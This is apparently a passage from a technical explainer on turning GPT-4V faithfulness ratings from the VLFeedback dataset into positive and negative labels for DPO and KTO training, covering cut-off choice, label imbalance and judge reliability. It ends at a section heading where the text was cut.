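# Turning visual faithfulness scores into training labels: cut-offs, discarded middle scores and learning from negatives only

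## What are visual faithfulness scores, and why turn them into positive and negative examples?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and writes text in reply. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and charts, and answer questions about medical images. The models also hallucinate, meaning they make statements the image does not support. A visual faithfulness score measures how well a single answer agrees with its image. Either a person or another model assigns the score. Developers collect many of these scores to train models to answer more faithfully, but two widely used training methods cannot use a score directly. One needs pairs of better and worse answers, and the other needs answers labelled good or bad.

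### How the models write, and how they go wrong

*Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, which has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts those into a form the language model can process alongside text, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token and appends it to the text so far. The next step depends on the image, the question and everything already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

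This procedure doesn't check the text against the picture. If "dog" is a likely continuation, the model may write it when the picture shows only a cat, and later words will then build on that error. Chen and colleagues give this example and another in which a model reports a person riding a bicycle when the image shows only the bicycle.

Larger and newer models still have this problem. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on original photographs and on copies with an essential part edited out. On the originals, GPT-5.2 recognized the part 93.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 98.3% of the time. On the edited copies, where the correct answer was "not visible", GPT-5.2 answered correctly 57.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 44.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.4%. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures hallucination on questions about objects, their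 attributes and their relations, and reports rates of 22.5% for GPT-5.2, 27.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 23.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

### What preference training adds

Developers traditionally train a language model in three stages, summarized in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to predict the next token of good answers to instructions. Preference training comes last and uses judgments about answers, so the model can learn what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

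The difference matters for hallucination because a model trained only to imitate good answers is never shown its own typical mistakes labelled as mistakes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model should know of a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. They add that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

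### The VLFeedback ratings

Much of the work on scores and labels for images uses one dataset, VLFeedback. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) first released it in *Silkie*, along with the Silkie model, which they trained on it. That release had 80,258 instructions (questions or requests about an image). In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) added 2,127 "red-teaming" instructions, which are meant to provoke unsafe answers, bringing the total to 82,385 over about 67,000 images.

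The instructions come from existing datasets. Over half come from SVIT (22,823) and LLaVA (19,614), for which a text-only model wrote questions from image descriptions. Another 13,770 concern images full of text, such as posters and documents. LRV contributes 12,357 demanding questions meant to test robustness, and ComVint contributes 2,384, some with misleading premises. Most of the rest are biomedical.

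For each instruction, Li and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of twelve and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from weak open models to GPT-4V, the vision model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4V then judged the answers. It received the image, the instruction and all four answers in one request, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, with a written reason for each rating. Judging the four answers together kept the price down to about $0.0003 per rating, or $0.004 per instruction, which Li and colleagues estimated was roughly 1/45 of the cost of human annotation. At that rate, rating the whole collection cost about $330. GPT-4V and human raters agreed on which of two answers was better 76% of the time.

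The rubric for visual faithfulness defines the grades as follows.

| Grade | Label | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significantly inaccurate | The answer does not match the image |
| 2 | Some inaccuracy / minor deviations | The answer has some errors or small departures from the image |
| 3 | Moderately faithful | The answer is broadly right but may have subtle errors |
| 4 | Faithful | The answer agrees with what the image shows |
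| 5 | Highly faithful | The answer reflects the image accurately |

The ends of this scale are clearly different, but scores in the middle are hard to tell apart. A judge could reasonably score the same small mistake as 2 ("minor deviations") or 3 ("subtle inaccuracies"), and 4 differs from 5 only in degree.

In one example from the *Silkie* paper, four models had to say whether the tent in a picture had a red and black checkered pattern on top. Three said yes. The fourth said no, described the tent as striped in yellow and white, and explained that the checkered pattern was on an umbrella. GPT-4V, the judge, ranked the fourth answer first for faithfulness and ranked the other three equally.

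The distribution of ratings was published as a bar chart without printed counts, so its shape is known better than the exact numbers. Li and colleagues write that most answers scored "exceeding 4" for helpfulness, that a notable portion received the lowest grade, and that the faithfulness ratings follow nearly the same pattern. "Exceeding 4" almost certainly includes 4 itself. The twelve models' faithfulness averages have a mean of only about 3.1, so if more than half of the answers had scored 5, the rest would have had to average close to 1. Average faithfulness ranged from 4.60 for GPT-4V, which was rating its own answers, to 1.52 for MMICL-Vicuna-13B. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat tied for second at 3.58.

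### What DPO and KTO need

Li and colleagues trained Silkie with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. DPO needs preference pairs: two answers to the same image and question, one positive and one negative. In the version for images, training minimizes this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where}\quad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,v)}$$

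Here $v$ is the image, $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the positive answer and $y_l$ is the negative one ("w" and "l" stand for winner and loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model being trained, which has parameters $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become, and its logarithm $h(y)$ is called the answer's log-ratio. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in probabilities is enough to make the loss small.

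At the start of training, the fraction equals 1 for both answers, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the positive answer's log-ratio to 2 and lowers the negative answer's to −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket equals $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so values of −2 and −7 would give the same loss, even though the positive answer would have become less likely than it was at the start.

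Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

DPO needs pairs of answers so that one term in its reward formula cancels. Its goal is to earn a high reward (a number for how good an answer is) without straying far from the reference model. For the model that best meets this goal, written $\pi^*$, the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta \log Z$. $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer to the question, which can't be computed directly for a language model. But $Z$ is the same for all answers to one question, so the $\beta \log Z$ term cancels when DPO subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another.

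Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), developed by Ethayarajh and colleagues, uses single answers, each marked desirable or undesirable. It compares each answer with an estimated baseline instead of a rival answer, so one question may contribute only a positive example and another only a negative one. For data that comes as ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the simplest approach is to set a threshold, treat answers that score above it as desirable and those below it as undesirable, and give extreme scores more weight.

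### Three ways to use a score

Song (2026) surveys such pipelines in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* and treats the step from judgment to training signal as a design choice separate from the choice of loss. A developer with faithfulness scores can rank the answers to each question and pair them, train on the scores directly, or apply cut-offs.

For example, four descriptions of a photograph of a grey cat asleep on a blue sofa beside a closed laptop might be scored this way. The first gets every detail right and scores 5. The second, "a cat on a sofa near a laptop", is correct but vague and scores 4. The third is as detailed as the first but wrongly describes the laptop as open, and it scores 3. The fourth describes a dog chewing a ball and scores 1.

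**Ranking and pairing.** With $K$ answers and no ties there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give six: 5 over 4, 5 over 3, 5 over 1, 4 over 3, 4 over 1 and 3 over 1. The open-laptop answer, which scored 3, is the negative in two pairs and the positive in one. The vague but correct answer, which scored 4, is the negative only against the best answer. DPO treats 5 over 4 the same as 5 over 1, because its loss has no term for the size of the score gap.

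Li and colleagues built the training data for Silkie this way, but they ranked answers by the average of all three ratings rather than by faithfulness alone. Four answers to each of 82,385 instructions would give about 494,000 pairs, but the dataset has 399,400, which suggests that discarding ties removed about a fifth. Training Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs raised its score from 1439.1 to 1539.6 on the perception half of MME, a broad test of image understanding, and from 2.89 to 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test on which higher is better.

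Choosing positives by their ratings gave a higher MME perception score than two simpler rules. The score fell to 1210.0 when Li and colleagues always took GPT-4V's answer as the positive, whatever its rating, and to 1333.5 when they took the longest answer. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers did better on perception (1582.5) but hurt performance on MathVista and MMMU, two tests of reasoning about images on which Silkie improved.

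A method can also train on the numeric score directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. In the example the average is 3.25, so the four answers receive +1.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −2.25. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely. However, GRPO samples answers from the model being trained, so it does not directly apply to a stored collection of answers written by twelve other models.

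Other methods do work on stored data. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) trains on numeric ratings of several answers to the same prompt, and it beat a DPO baseline on a text dataset with GPT-4 ratings. The method in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) needs only one answer per prompt, with a numeric reward.

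Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, make the term $Z$ computable by replacing each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's own answers to that question that score no higher. Because quantiles have a known distribution, $Z$ can be calculated, and every answer gets a fixed target for how much its probability should change. Suppose the reference model writes only the four cat descriptions, each equally often. Their quantiles are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$, the targets multiply the four probabilities by 1.82, 1.10, 0.67 and 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, closer to what Matrenok and colleagues use, the multipliers are 3.67, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.002, so the vague but correct answer becomes less likely instead of more likely.

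Matrenok and colleagues argue that a score holds strictly more information than a comparison. If both answers in a pair are better than what the model now writes, DPO still trains the model away from one of them. On LeetCode programming problems, their method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO. The score there was the share of test cases a program passed, which is about as exact as a score can be. A judge's scores of 3 for one photograph and 4 for another are much less exact, so the case for training on them directly is weaker.

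With **cut-offs**, the developer decides in advance which scores count as good and which as bad. Chen and colleagues, for instance, treated VLFeedback answers with faithfulness scores above four as positive and those below two as negative, which on whole-number grades means 5 and 1. The accurate cat description becomes a positive example, the dog description becomes a negative one, and the other two are discarded.

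| Score | Pairs as positive / negative | Distance from group average | Target multiplier ($\beta = 0.5$) | Label with cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 / 0 | +1.75 | 1.82 | positive |
| 4 | 2 / 1 | +0.75 | 1.10 | dropped |
| 3 | 1 / 2 | −0.25 | 0.67 | dropped |
| 1 | 0 / 3 | −2.25 | 0.41 | negative |

Cut-offs label each answer separately by its own score, regardless of how the other answers to the question scored. A question yields a preference pair only if it has both a positive and a negative answer, as the cat photograph does. Scores of 5, 5, 4 and 3 would give two positives and no pair, while scores of 3, 2, 1 and 1 would give two negatives and no pair. KTO can train on the labelled answers from all three examples, but DPO has to leave out the last two.

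Cut-offs are attractive because they rely on the judge only where the rubric is clearest. They prevent a correct answer from becoming a negative just because a better one exists, or an answer with a known error from becoming a positive just because a worse one exists. A developer can also split ranked pairs into single examples, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did for KTO, but the labels then still depend on the answers being compared, so the vague but correct cat description would count as a positive twice and as a negative once. In the same example, cut-offs discard half of the answers, including one with nothing wrong in it.

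## Where should the cut-offs go?

Chen and colleagues counted VLFeedback answers scoring "above four" as positive and "below two" as negative. They needed a rule only for this dataset, because the other three they trained on already came as preference pairs. They varied their method's design only in experiments on one of those three, so they didn't compare this rule with any other. Arguments about where to put the cut-offs therefore have to draw on how much data a rule leaves, the theory behind preference training, and work on image-generating models, where researchers have moved the cut-off and measured the result.

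### Two readings of one rule

GPT-4V gave whole-number grades, so taken literally, the rule sets 5 against 1. But Li and colleagues, describing the same ratings, wrote "exceeding 4" when they almost certainly meant 4 or higher. Chen and colleagues may have used "above four" just as loosely. If so, the rule sets 4 and 5 against 1 and 2.

The literal reading limits negatives to answers that fit the rubric's description "significantly inaccurate", while the loose reading also allows some with only "minor deviations" from the image. A three-sentence description with one wrong color could then be a negative, and a method that makes the whole answer less likely also makes its two correct sentences less likely.

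The reading also changes how much data survives. Let $p$ be the share of answers that become positive and $n$ the share that become negative. If the four answers to a question get their grades independently, the chance that the question has at least one of each is

$$P(\text{both labels}) = 1-(1-p)^4-(1-n)^4+(1-p-n)^4.$$

The second term removes questions with no positive, and the third removes questions with no negative. The last term adds back the questions with neither, which the formula has subtracted twice.

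Suppose grades 1 to 5 make up 5%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 25% of the answers. The literal reading then keeps 30% of answers, and 10.9% of questions have both labels. The loose reading keeps 80% of answers, and 56.6% of questions have both labels.

These shares are invented, because the published chart of VLFeedback's ratings has no printed counts. They probably skew too high, since they average 3.60 and the twelve models' published faithfulness scores average about 3.1. Shares of 25, 15, 5, 35 and 20% for grades 1 to 5 fit better. Their average is 3.10, just over half of the answers score 4 or 5, and the lowest grade has the "notable portion" that Li and colleagues describe. The table compares the two sets of shares.

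| Positive / negative grades | Kept, few 1s | Both labels, few 1s | Kept, many 1s | Both labels, many 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 1 | 30% | 10.9% | 45% | 36.6% |
| 5 / 1–2 | 45% | 36.6% | 60% | 48.6% |
| 4–5 / 1 | 65% | 17.5% | 80% | 64.4% |
| 4–5 / 1–2 | 80% | 56.6% | 95% | 82.9% |
| 4–5 / 1–3 (one cut-off) | 100% | 84.5% | 100% | 86.7% |

The two rules that accept only 1s as negatives are the most sensitive to how often the judge gives a 1. If it gives a 1 to 25% of the answers instead of 5%, the share of questions with both labels more than triples under either rule but hardly changes with a single cut-off.

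All of these figures are optimistic because they assume independence, while some images are easier than others. Suppose that on half of the questions 90% of answers are positive and none are negative, while on the other half 30% are positive and 40% negative. The overall shares are still 60% and 20%, as in the loose reading with few 1s. However, the easy questions never have both labels, so the share of questions with both falls from 56.6% to 31.9%.

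This matters most for DPO, which needs pairs. A question with four answers yields $12pn$ positive-negative pairs on average. Few answers in VLFeedback score 1, so its 82,385 questions would yield about 12,400 pairs under the literal reading and 118,600 under the loose one. Ranking each question's answers by faithfulness and pairing any two with different scores would give about 371,000.

Some evidence suggests that 12,400 pairs may be too few. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on random fractions of their 399,400 pairs, performance stayed almost flat up to one fifth of the data, or about 80,000 pairs. At that point the model scored 45.1 on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills, compared with 45.7 before training and 49.9 after training on all the pairs.

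However, a random fraction includes many pairs whose answers differ by a single grade, while cut-offs keep only pairs whose answers are far apart. In another experiment, Li and colleagues took 1,400 questions and paired only the highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked. Training on this small set improved scores on the perception half of MME and on MM-Vet, but left the hallucination score on MMHal-Bench roughly unchanged. Well-separated pairs may therefore be more useful than the same number of ordinary pairs, but Li and colleagues did not train on 1,400 ordinary pairs for comparison.

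Both KTO and the method from Chen and colleagues can use unpaired answers, so the share kept is the relevant column for them. Even under the literal reading with few 1s, about 99,000 answers remain, though only about 16,500 of those are negative.

### The ideal cut-off differs between questions

The theory behind DPO implies a cut-off of its own. DPO's goal of a high reward without much change from the reference model means finding the model $\pi$ that maximizes

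$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$R(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The best model under this goal multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,v)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,v)\,\frac{e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z(x,v)},\qquad Z(x,v)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,v)\,e^{R(y')/\beta}.$$

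Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An answer becomes more likely only if the fraction is greater than 1, and taking logarithms turns that condition into

$$R(y)>\beta\log Z(x,v).$$

*Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from this inequality. The right-hand side is the ideal cut-off between positive and negative answers. It depends on the image and the question, and nobody can compute it exactly because it contains $Z$.

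The sum is easy to compute in a small example, though. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives one of two equally likely answers to a question about an image. If the answers have rewards of 5 and 3, then $Z$ is $(e^5+e^3)/2=84.2$, and the ideal cut-off is $\log 84.2=4.43$. If the two answers for a second image have rewards of 3 and 1, the ideal cut-off is 2.43. An answer with a reward of 3 should therefore become less likely on the first image and more likely on the second. A single cut-off would give it the same label on both images, so at least one label would be wrong.

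Using two cut-offs can avoid the error. If 5 counts as positive and 1 as negative, both answers that score 3 are discarded and the remaining labels are right. This holds in general under the literal reading of Chen and colleagues' rule, if the grades are the rewards. $Z$ is an average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, so the ideal cut-off lies between the lowest and highest rewards those answers earn, which on this scale means between 1 and 5. The ideal cut-off therefore never makes a 5 negative or a 1 positive, whatever the question.

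Under the loose reading, by contrast, the rule can label an answer wrongly. When the two equally likely answers score 5 and 4, the ideal cut-off is 4.62, so the answer scoring 4 should become less likely, but the rule labels it positive. When they score 2 and 1, the ideal cut-off is 1.62, so the answer scoring 2 should become more likely, but the rule labels it negative.

The ideal cut-off also depends on $\beta$. If the reference model wrote the four descriptions of the cat photograph (scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1) equally often, the cut-off would be 3.46 with $\beta=5$, 4.03 with $\beta=1$ and 4.86 with $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the cut-off moves from near the average score, which is 3.25 here, toward the best score. The vague but correct description, which scored 4, is therefore a positive with $\beta=5$ and a negative with the two smaller values.

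The ideal cut-off is never below the average reward of the reference model's own answers, so the published averages show roughly where a single cut-off would have to go. On VLFeedback, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that Chen and colleagues trained, averaged 3.58 for faithfulness, and GPT-4V averaged 4.60. If those answers are typical of each model, the ideal cut-off averages at least 3.58 across questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B and at least 4.60 for GPT-4V. A fixed cut-off that suits a weak model is therefore too lenient for a strong one.

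It's less clear that a developer who wants faithful answers should always use the ideal cut-off. Adding two points to every reward for a question also raises its cut-off by two points, so the labels depend only on differences in reward between answers to the same question. This helps if the second image in the example got low grades because the judge was harsh. But if both answers about that image were inaccurate, training with the ideal cut-off still makes the better one more likely, errors included. A fixed cut-off would label both answers negative, which may be closer to what the developer wants.

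### One cut-off for every question

Bai and colleagues replace the ideal cut-off with a single number, $\tau$, taken from the distribution of scores. They work on models that generate images from text, so their scores rate an image against its prompt, or its general appeal, and most come from reward models (models trained to predict such ratings). Their default for $\tau$ is the median. An image whose score $s$ is at least $\tau$ gets the label $l=1$, and any other image gets $l=0$. Training then minimizes

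$$L_{\text{TG}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[w(s)\big(l\log\sigma(\beta h(y))+(1-l)\log(1-\sigma(\beta h(y)))\big)\Big],\qquad w(s)=1+c\,|s-\tau|,$$

where $h(y)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, with a generated image in place of an answer. For a positive image, only the first term counts, and the loss falls as the image becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. For a negative image, only the second term counts, and the loss falls as the image becomes less likely.

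The weight $w(s)$ reduces the influence of middle scores gradually, whereas a second cut-off discards them. If a developer applied the method to VLFeedback's grades with $\tau=3.5$ and $c=5$, the value that Bai and colleagues use, grades 1 to 5 would get weights of 13.5, 8.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 8.5. Few answers are graded 1, and those graded 3 or 4 make up 55% of the data but would get only 32% of the total weight. They would still influence training in the direction of their labels, and even an answer that scores exactly $\tau$ would have a weight of 1 rather than 0.

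The right value of $c$ depends on the units of the score. Scores from the reward model HPSv2.1 fall in such a narrow range that training one model raised their average only from 0.245 to 0.262. With $c=5$, an image 0.02 away from the cut-off would get a weight of 1.1, so the weighting would have almost no effect. On ImageReward, another reward model, an image could easily be a full point away and get a weight of 6. Images from a model trained with $c=5$ beat images from one trained with $c=1$ between 59% and 67% of the time, depending on the reward model used to compare them. Bai and colleagues do not report a run with $c=0$, which would have shown what the weighting adds to a plain cut-off.

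They also offer a proof that the labels approach the ideal ones as the scores become less noisy and the estimate of $\tau$ improves. But in the proof they treat the ideal cut-off as the same for every prompt. In the two-image example, one label in four is wrong even though the scores have no noise and their median is exactly 3, and more data would not correct this. Bai and colleagues do acknowledge that a global threshold may be suboptimal when scores are distributed very differently across prompts, and they suggest that a separate threshold for each prompt might work better.

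### Fixed grades or percentiles

With a fixed cut-off such as "above four", a positive label keeps the meaning the rubric gives those scores. A percentile cut-off instead fixes roughly how many answers are labelled positive, so the label's meaning depends on who wrote the answers.

VLFeedback's average scores show how much a median cut-off can depend on which model wrote the answers. GPT-4V's answers averaged 4.60, which is possible only if at least 60% of them scored 5. Their median is therefore 5, and a cut at the median would turn every 4 into a negative, even though 4 means "faithful" in the rubric. MMICL-Vicuna-13B's answers averaged 1.52, so their median can't be higher than 2, and the same rule would turn answers with "some inaccuracy" into positives. Pooling all twelve models makes the problem harder to see but doesn't remove it, because the cut-off then depends on the mix of models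 in the pool.

Whole-number grades cause a second difficulty, because a percentile can't separate answers with the same grade. With the first set of invented shares, the median grade is 4, so a cut-off at the median labels 60% of answers positive. The 70th percentile is also 4, so using it as the cut-off gives the same labels.

Percentiles make more sense for reward models, whose scores often have no stated meaning. For example, there is no rubric for judging whether an ImageReward score of 0.4 is good. Bai and colleagues tested how much the choice of percentile matters for such scores. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of human choices between generated images, and moved the cut-off from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The table gives average ImageReward scores on three sets of test prompts. For comparison, the last two rows give scores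 for the original model and for one that only imitated the positive images.

| Percentile used as the cut-off | Pick-a-Pic | PartiPrompts | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 30th | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 50th (median) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 70th | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 90th | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Original model | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Imitation of positives | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

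The large drop comes between the median and the 70th percentile on all three sets of prompts. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, a cut-off at the 70th or 90th percentile did worse than imitating the positives. Bai and colleagues attribute this to too few positives, and the weaker result at the 10th percentile to the many poor images counted as positive.

The difference between the 30th percentile and the median is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues report a second set of results for their default median setting, with ImageReward scores that differ from those in the sweep by 0.003 to 0.009. The 30th percentile's lead on Pick-a-Pic, 0.009, is no bigger than the largest of these differences. The median's leads on the other two sets of prompts, 0.04 and 0.06, are more convincing.

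The best cut-off also depends on the measure. The 90th percentile gave the highest CLIP score on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, and the 30th gave the highest score for visual appeal. CLIP is a model that rates how well an image matches its text, which is the nearest equivalent here to visual faithfulness. A developer who cares about that match would choose a different cut-off than a developer who cares about general preference.

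### A median that makes a quarter of the images positive

Bai and colleagues write that cutting Pick-a-Pic v2 at the median gave them 237,530 positives and 690,538 negatives, which is 25.6% positive. Their rule can't produce that split. It labels an image positive if its score is at or above the median, which is true of at least half of any set of scores, and ties can only increase that share.

The explanation is almost certainly an earlier paper, *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024), which adapted KTO to image generators under the name Diffusion-KTO. It used the same training dataset and reports exactly the same two counts, but it used a different rule, labelling an image positive if people had preferred it in at least one comparison and negative otherwise. Bai and colleagues say they converted the comparisons as Diffusion-KTO did,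 to keep the two methods comparable.

The two descriptions would be consistent if the published rule accepted only images *above* the median. Bai and colleagues say they scored each image by the number of comparisons it won. If 74.4% of the images never won, the median number of wins is zero, so being above the median means being "preferred at least once". Accepting images at or above the median, as the published rule does, would make every image positive.

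In the main comparison on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Bai and colleagues' method scored 0.67 on ImageReward and Diffusion-KTO scored 0.64. If both methods used the same labels, the gap comes from the loss, the weighting or the training settings, not the position of the cut-off. If the sweep had used raw win counts, its cut-offs at the 10th, 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles would all have been zero, and its four runs would have had identical labels. Their results differ far too much for that, so the sweep probably used a finer score. Bai and colleagues report the number of positives only for the median, so the split at the other settings is uncertain.

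Diffusion-KTO provides a cleaner comparison of two cut-offs, because its developers describe exactly which images changed labels. Some images had won all of their comparisons, some had won a few and lost others, and most had never won. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues labelled only the first group positive in one version and the first two groups positive in another. The more lenient rule gave a higher average on PickScore, a model that predicts human preferences, so images with a mixed record were more useful as positives than as negatives. No third version left the mixed images out, so the experiment doesn't show whether discarding them would have worked better still.

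An image may have a mixed record in these comparisons because it lost to excellent rivals, whereas an answer with a middling faithfulness score of 3 may contain an actual error. The lenient rule's success is therefore a weak reason to count answers that score 3 as positive, and a somewhat better reason to count those that score 4.

### Correcting for unequal numbers

Moving a cut-off changes both what the labels mean and how many examples carry each one. A cut at the 90th percentile sets a very high standard for positives, but it also leaves about nine negatives for every positive if the scores have few ties. Bai and colleagues' loss has no term to correct for this imbalance, so their sweep can't separate the two effects.

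Ethayarajh and colleagues, who advise a single threshold for ratings and more weight for extreme scores, don't say where the threshold should go. They do give a rule for the imbalance it creates. KTO multiplies the loss on positives by a constant $\lambda_D$ and the loss on negatives by $\lambda_U$ (the letters stand for "desirable" and "undesirable"). With $n_D$ positives and $n_U$ negatives, they found it generally best to choose the constants so that

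$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}.$$

The total weight of the positives is then 1 to 1.5 times that of the negatives. Under the literal reading of Chen and colleagues' rule, the first set of invented shares gives five positives for every negative. With $\lambda_D=1$, staying within that range requires a $\lambda_U$ between 3.3 and 5. The second set gives four positives for every five negatives, so with $\lambda_U=1$, $\lambda_D$ must be between 1.25 and 1.9. A developer therefore has to count the labels before choosing the weights, and weights chosen for one judge may be wrong for another that gives extreme scores more often.

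Giving too much weight to either positives or negatives can make a model perform worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a text model on equal numbers of positives and negatives and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With equal weights it scored 52.6. Halving the weight on positives cut the score to 30.5, and doubling it gave 45.3. A cut-off that left twice as many negatives as positives would create the same imbalance as halving the weight on positives, unless the developer corrected for it.

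With the correction, KTO works even when the labels are very uneven. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the positives when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, and still got better results than DPO with all of the data. A shortage of positives alone is therefore less likely to explain the poor results at high percentiles in Bai and colleagues' image-generation sweep, though they used a different loss on a different kind of model.

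The recommended range may not suit every task. Diffusion-KTO worked best when positive images outnumbered negative ones 4 to 1 in each training batch. The dataset had almost three negatives for every positive, so each positive image was used nearly twelve times as often as each negative one. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest letting negatives outweigh positives when avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones, as in preventing toxic text. Reducing hallucination could be a similar case, but they did not test it.

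## How well do the scores separate faithful from unfaithful text?

If the judge misreads a picture, it can give an accurate answer a score of 1, and that answer becomes a negative example wherever the cut-off is set. People have checked GPT-4V's judgments in VLFeedback, but only for overall quality. Two other studies come closer to testing visual faithfulness. One compares judges with people on the separate steps of an answer, and the other checks cut-offs against hand-made labels for single objects.

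### GPT-4V and human raters

Li and colleagues first compared GPT-4V's judgments with people's on 100 random pairs of answers from VLFeedback. Three people followed the same guidelines as GPT-4V and chose the better answer overall. On average, they agreed with it 83.1% of the time. For the larger release, Li and colleagues ran the test on 200 pairs, and people agreed with GPT-4V 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. On another 200 pairs from the red-teaming instructions, people agreed with GPT-4V 71% of the time and with each other 69%.

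The drop from 83.1% to 76% may be due to chance. With samples this small, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the first figure and 6 for the second.

Agreement also differs from accuracy. If GPT-4V and a person are equally reliable and make mistakes independently, 76% agreement means that each picks the better answer about 86% of the time, because $0.86^2+0.14^2\approx0.76$. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy could be lower.

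A bigger problem for cut-offs is that these tests compared pairs of answers, while a cut-off depends on each answer's own grade. A judge that graded every answer below 5 one point too high would still rank most pairs correctly. But every answer that should have received a 4 would receive a 5, making it a positive example under the literal reading of Chen and colleagues' rule.

Extreme grades can also be wrong. In one example from Li and colleagues, the question was whether an analog clock with a white frame hung on the wall. One answer said yes and gave its location, and all the human raters agreed that this was accurate. GPT-4V gave that answer a 1 for faithfulness and gave a 5 to another that denied there was a clock. Both readings of the rule would make the true answer a negative and the false one a positive. Li and colleagues picked this case to illustrate disagreement, so it doesn't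 show how common such reversals are.

Li and colleagues suggest that how helpful an answer seemed probably also influenced GPT-4V's faithfulness rating. Each of the twelve models had an average faithfulness score within 0.3 points of its average helpfulness score. This may be because better models are better at both, but GPT-4V could also mark down the faithfulness of a vague but accurate answer for being unhelpful.

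### GPT-4V as a judge of its own answers

In the first release, GPT-4V's own answers averaged 4.59 for faithfulness, and the next-highest model's averaged 3.63. Li and colleagues warn that GPT-4V, as the judge, may favor answers that share its characteristics, including a lot of detail. But GPT-4V was also probably the strongest model in the pool, and without grades from a second judge we can't tell how much of its lead is bias.

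GPT-4V's lead affects which answers become positives. To reach that average, at least 59% of its answers must have scored 5. It wrote about a twelfth of all the answers, so its 5s make up at least 4.9% of the total. If 20% to 25% of all answers scored 5, as in the invented shares used earlier, GPT-4V wrote at least a fifth to a quarter of the positives under the literal reading. A model trained on them would learn some of GPT-4V's style along with its accuracy.

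LLaVA-1.5-13B's average faithfulness score also fell from 3.63 in the first release to 2.87 in the second. The few instructions added in the second release can't explain the drop, because the average would have stayed above 3.4 even if the model had answered all of them and scored 1 every time. Li and colleagues don't explain it. Either some of the answers or grades changed, or one of the published averages is wrong.

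### Checking an answer step by step

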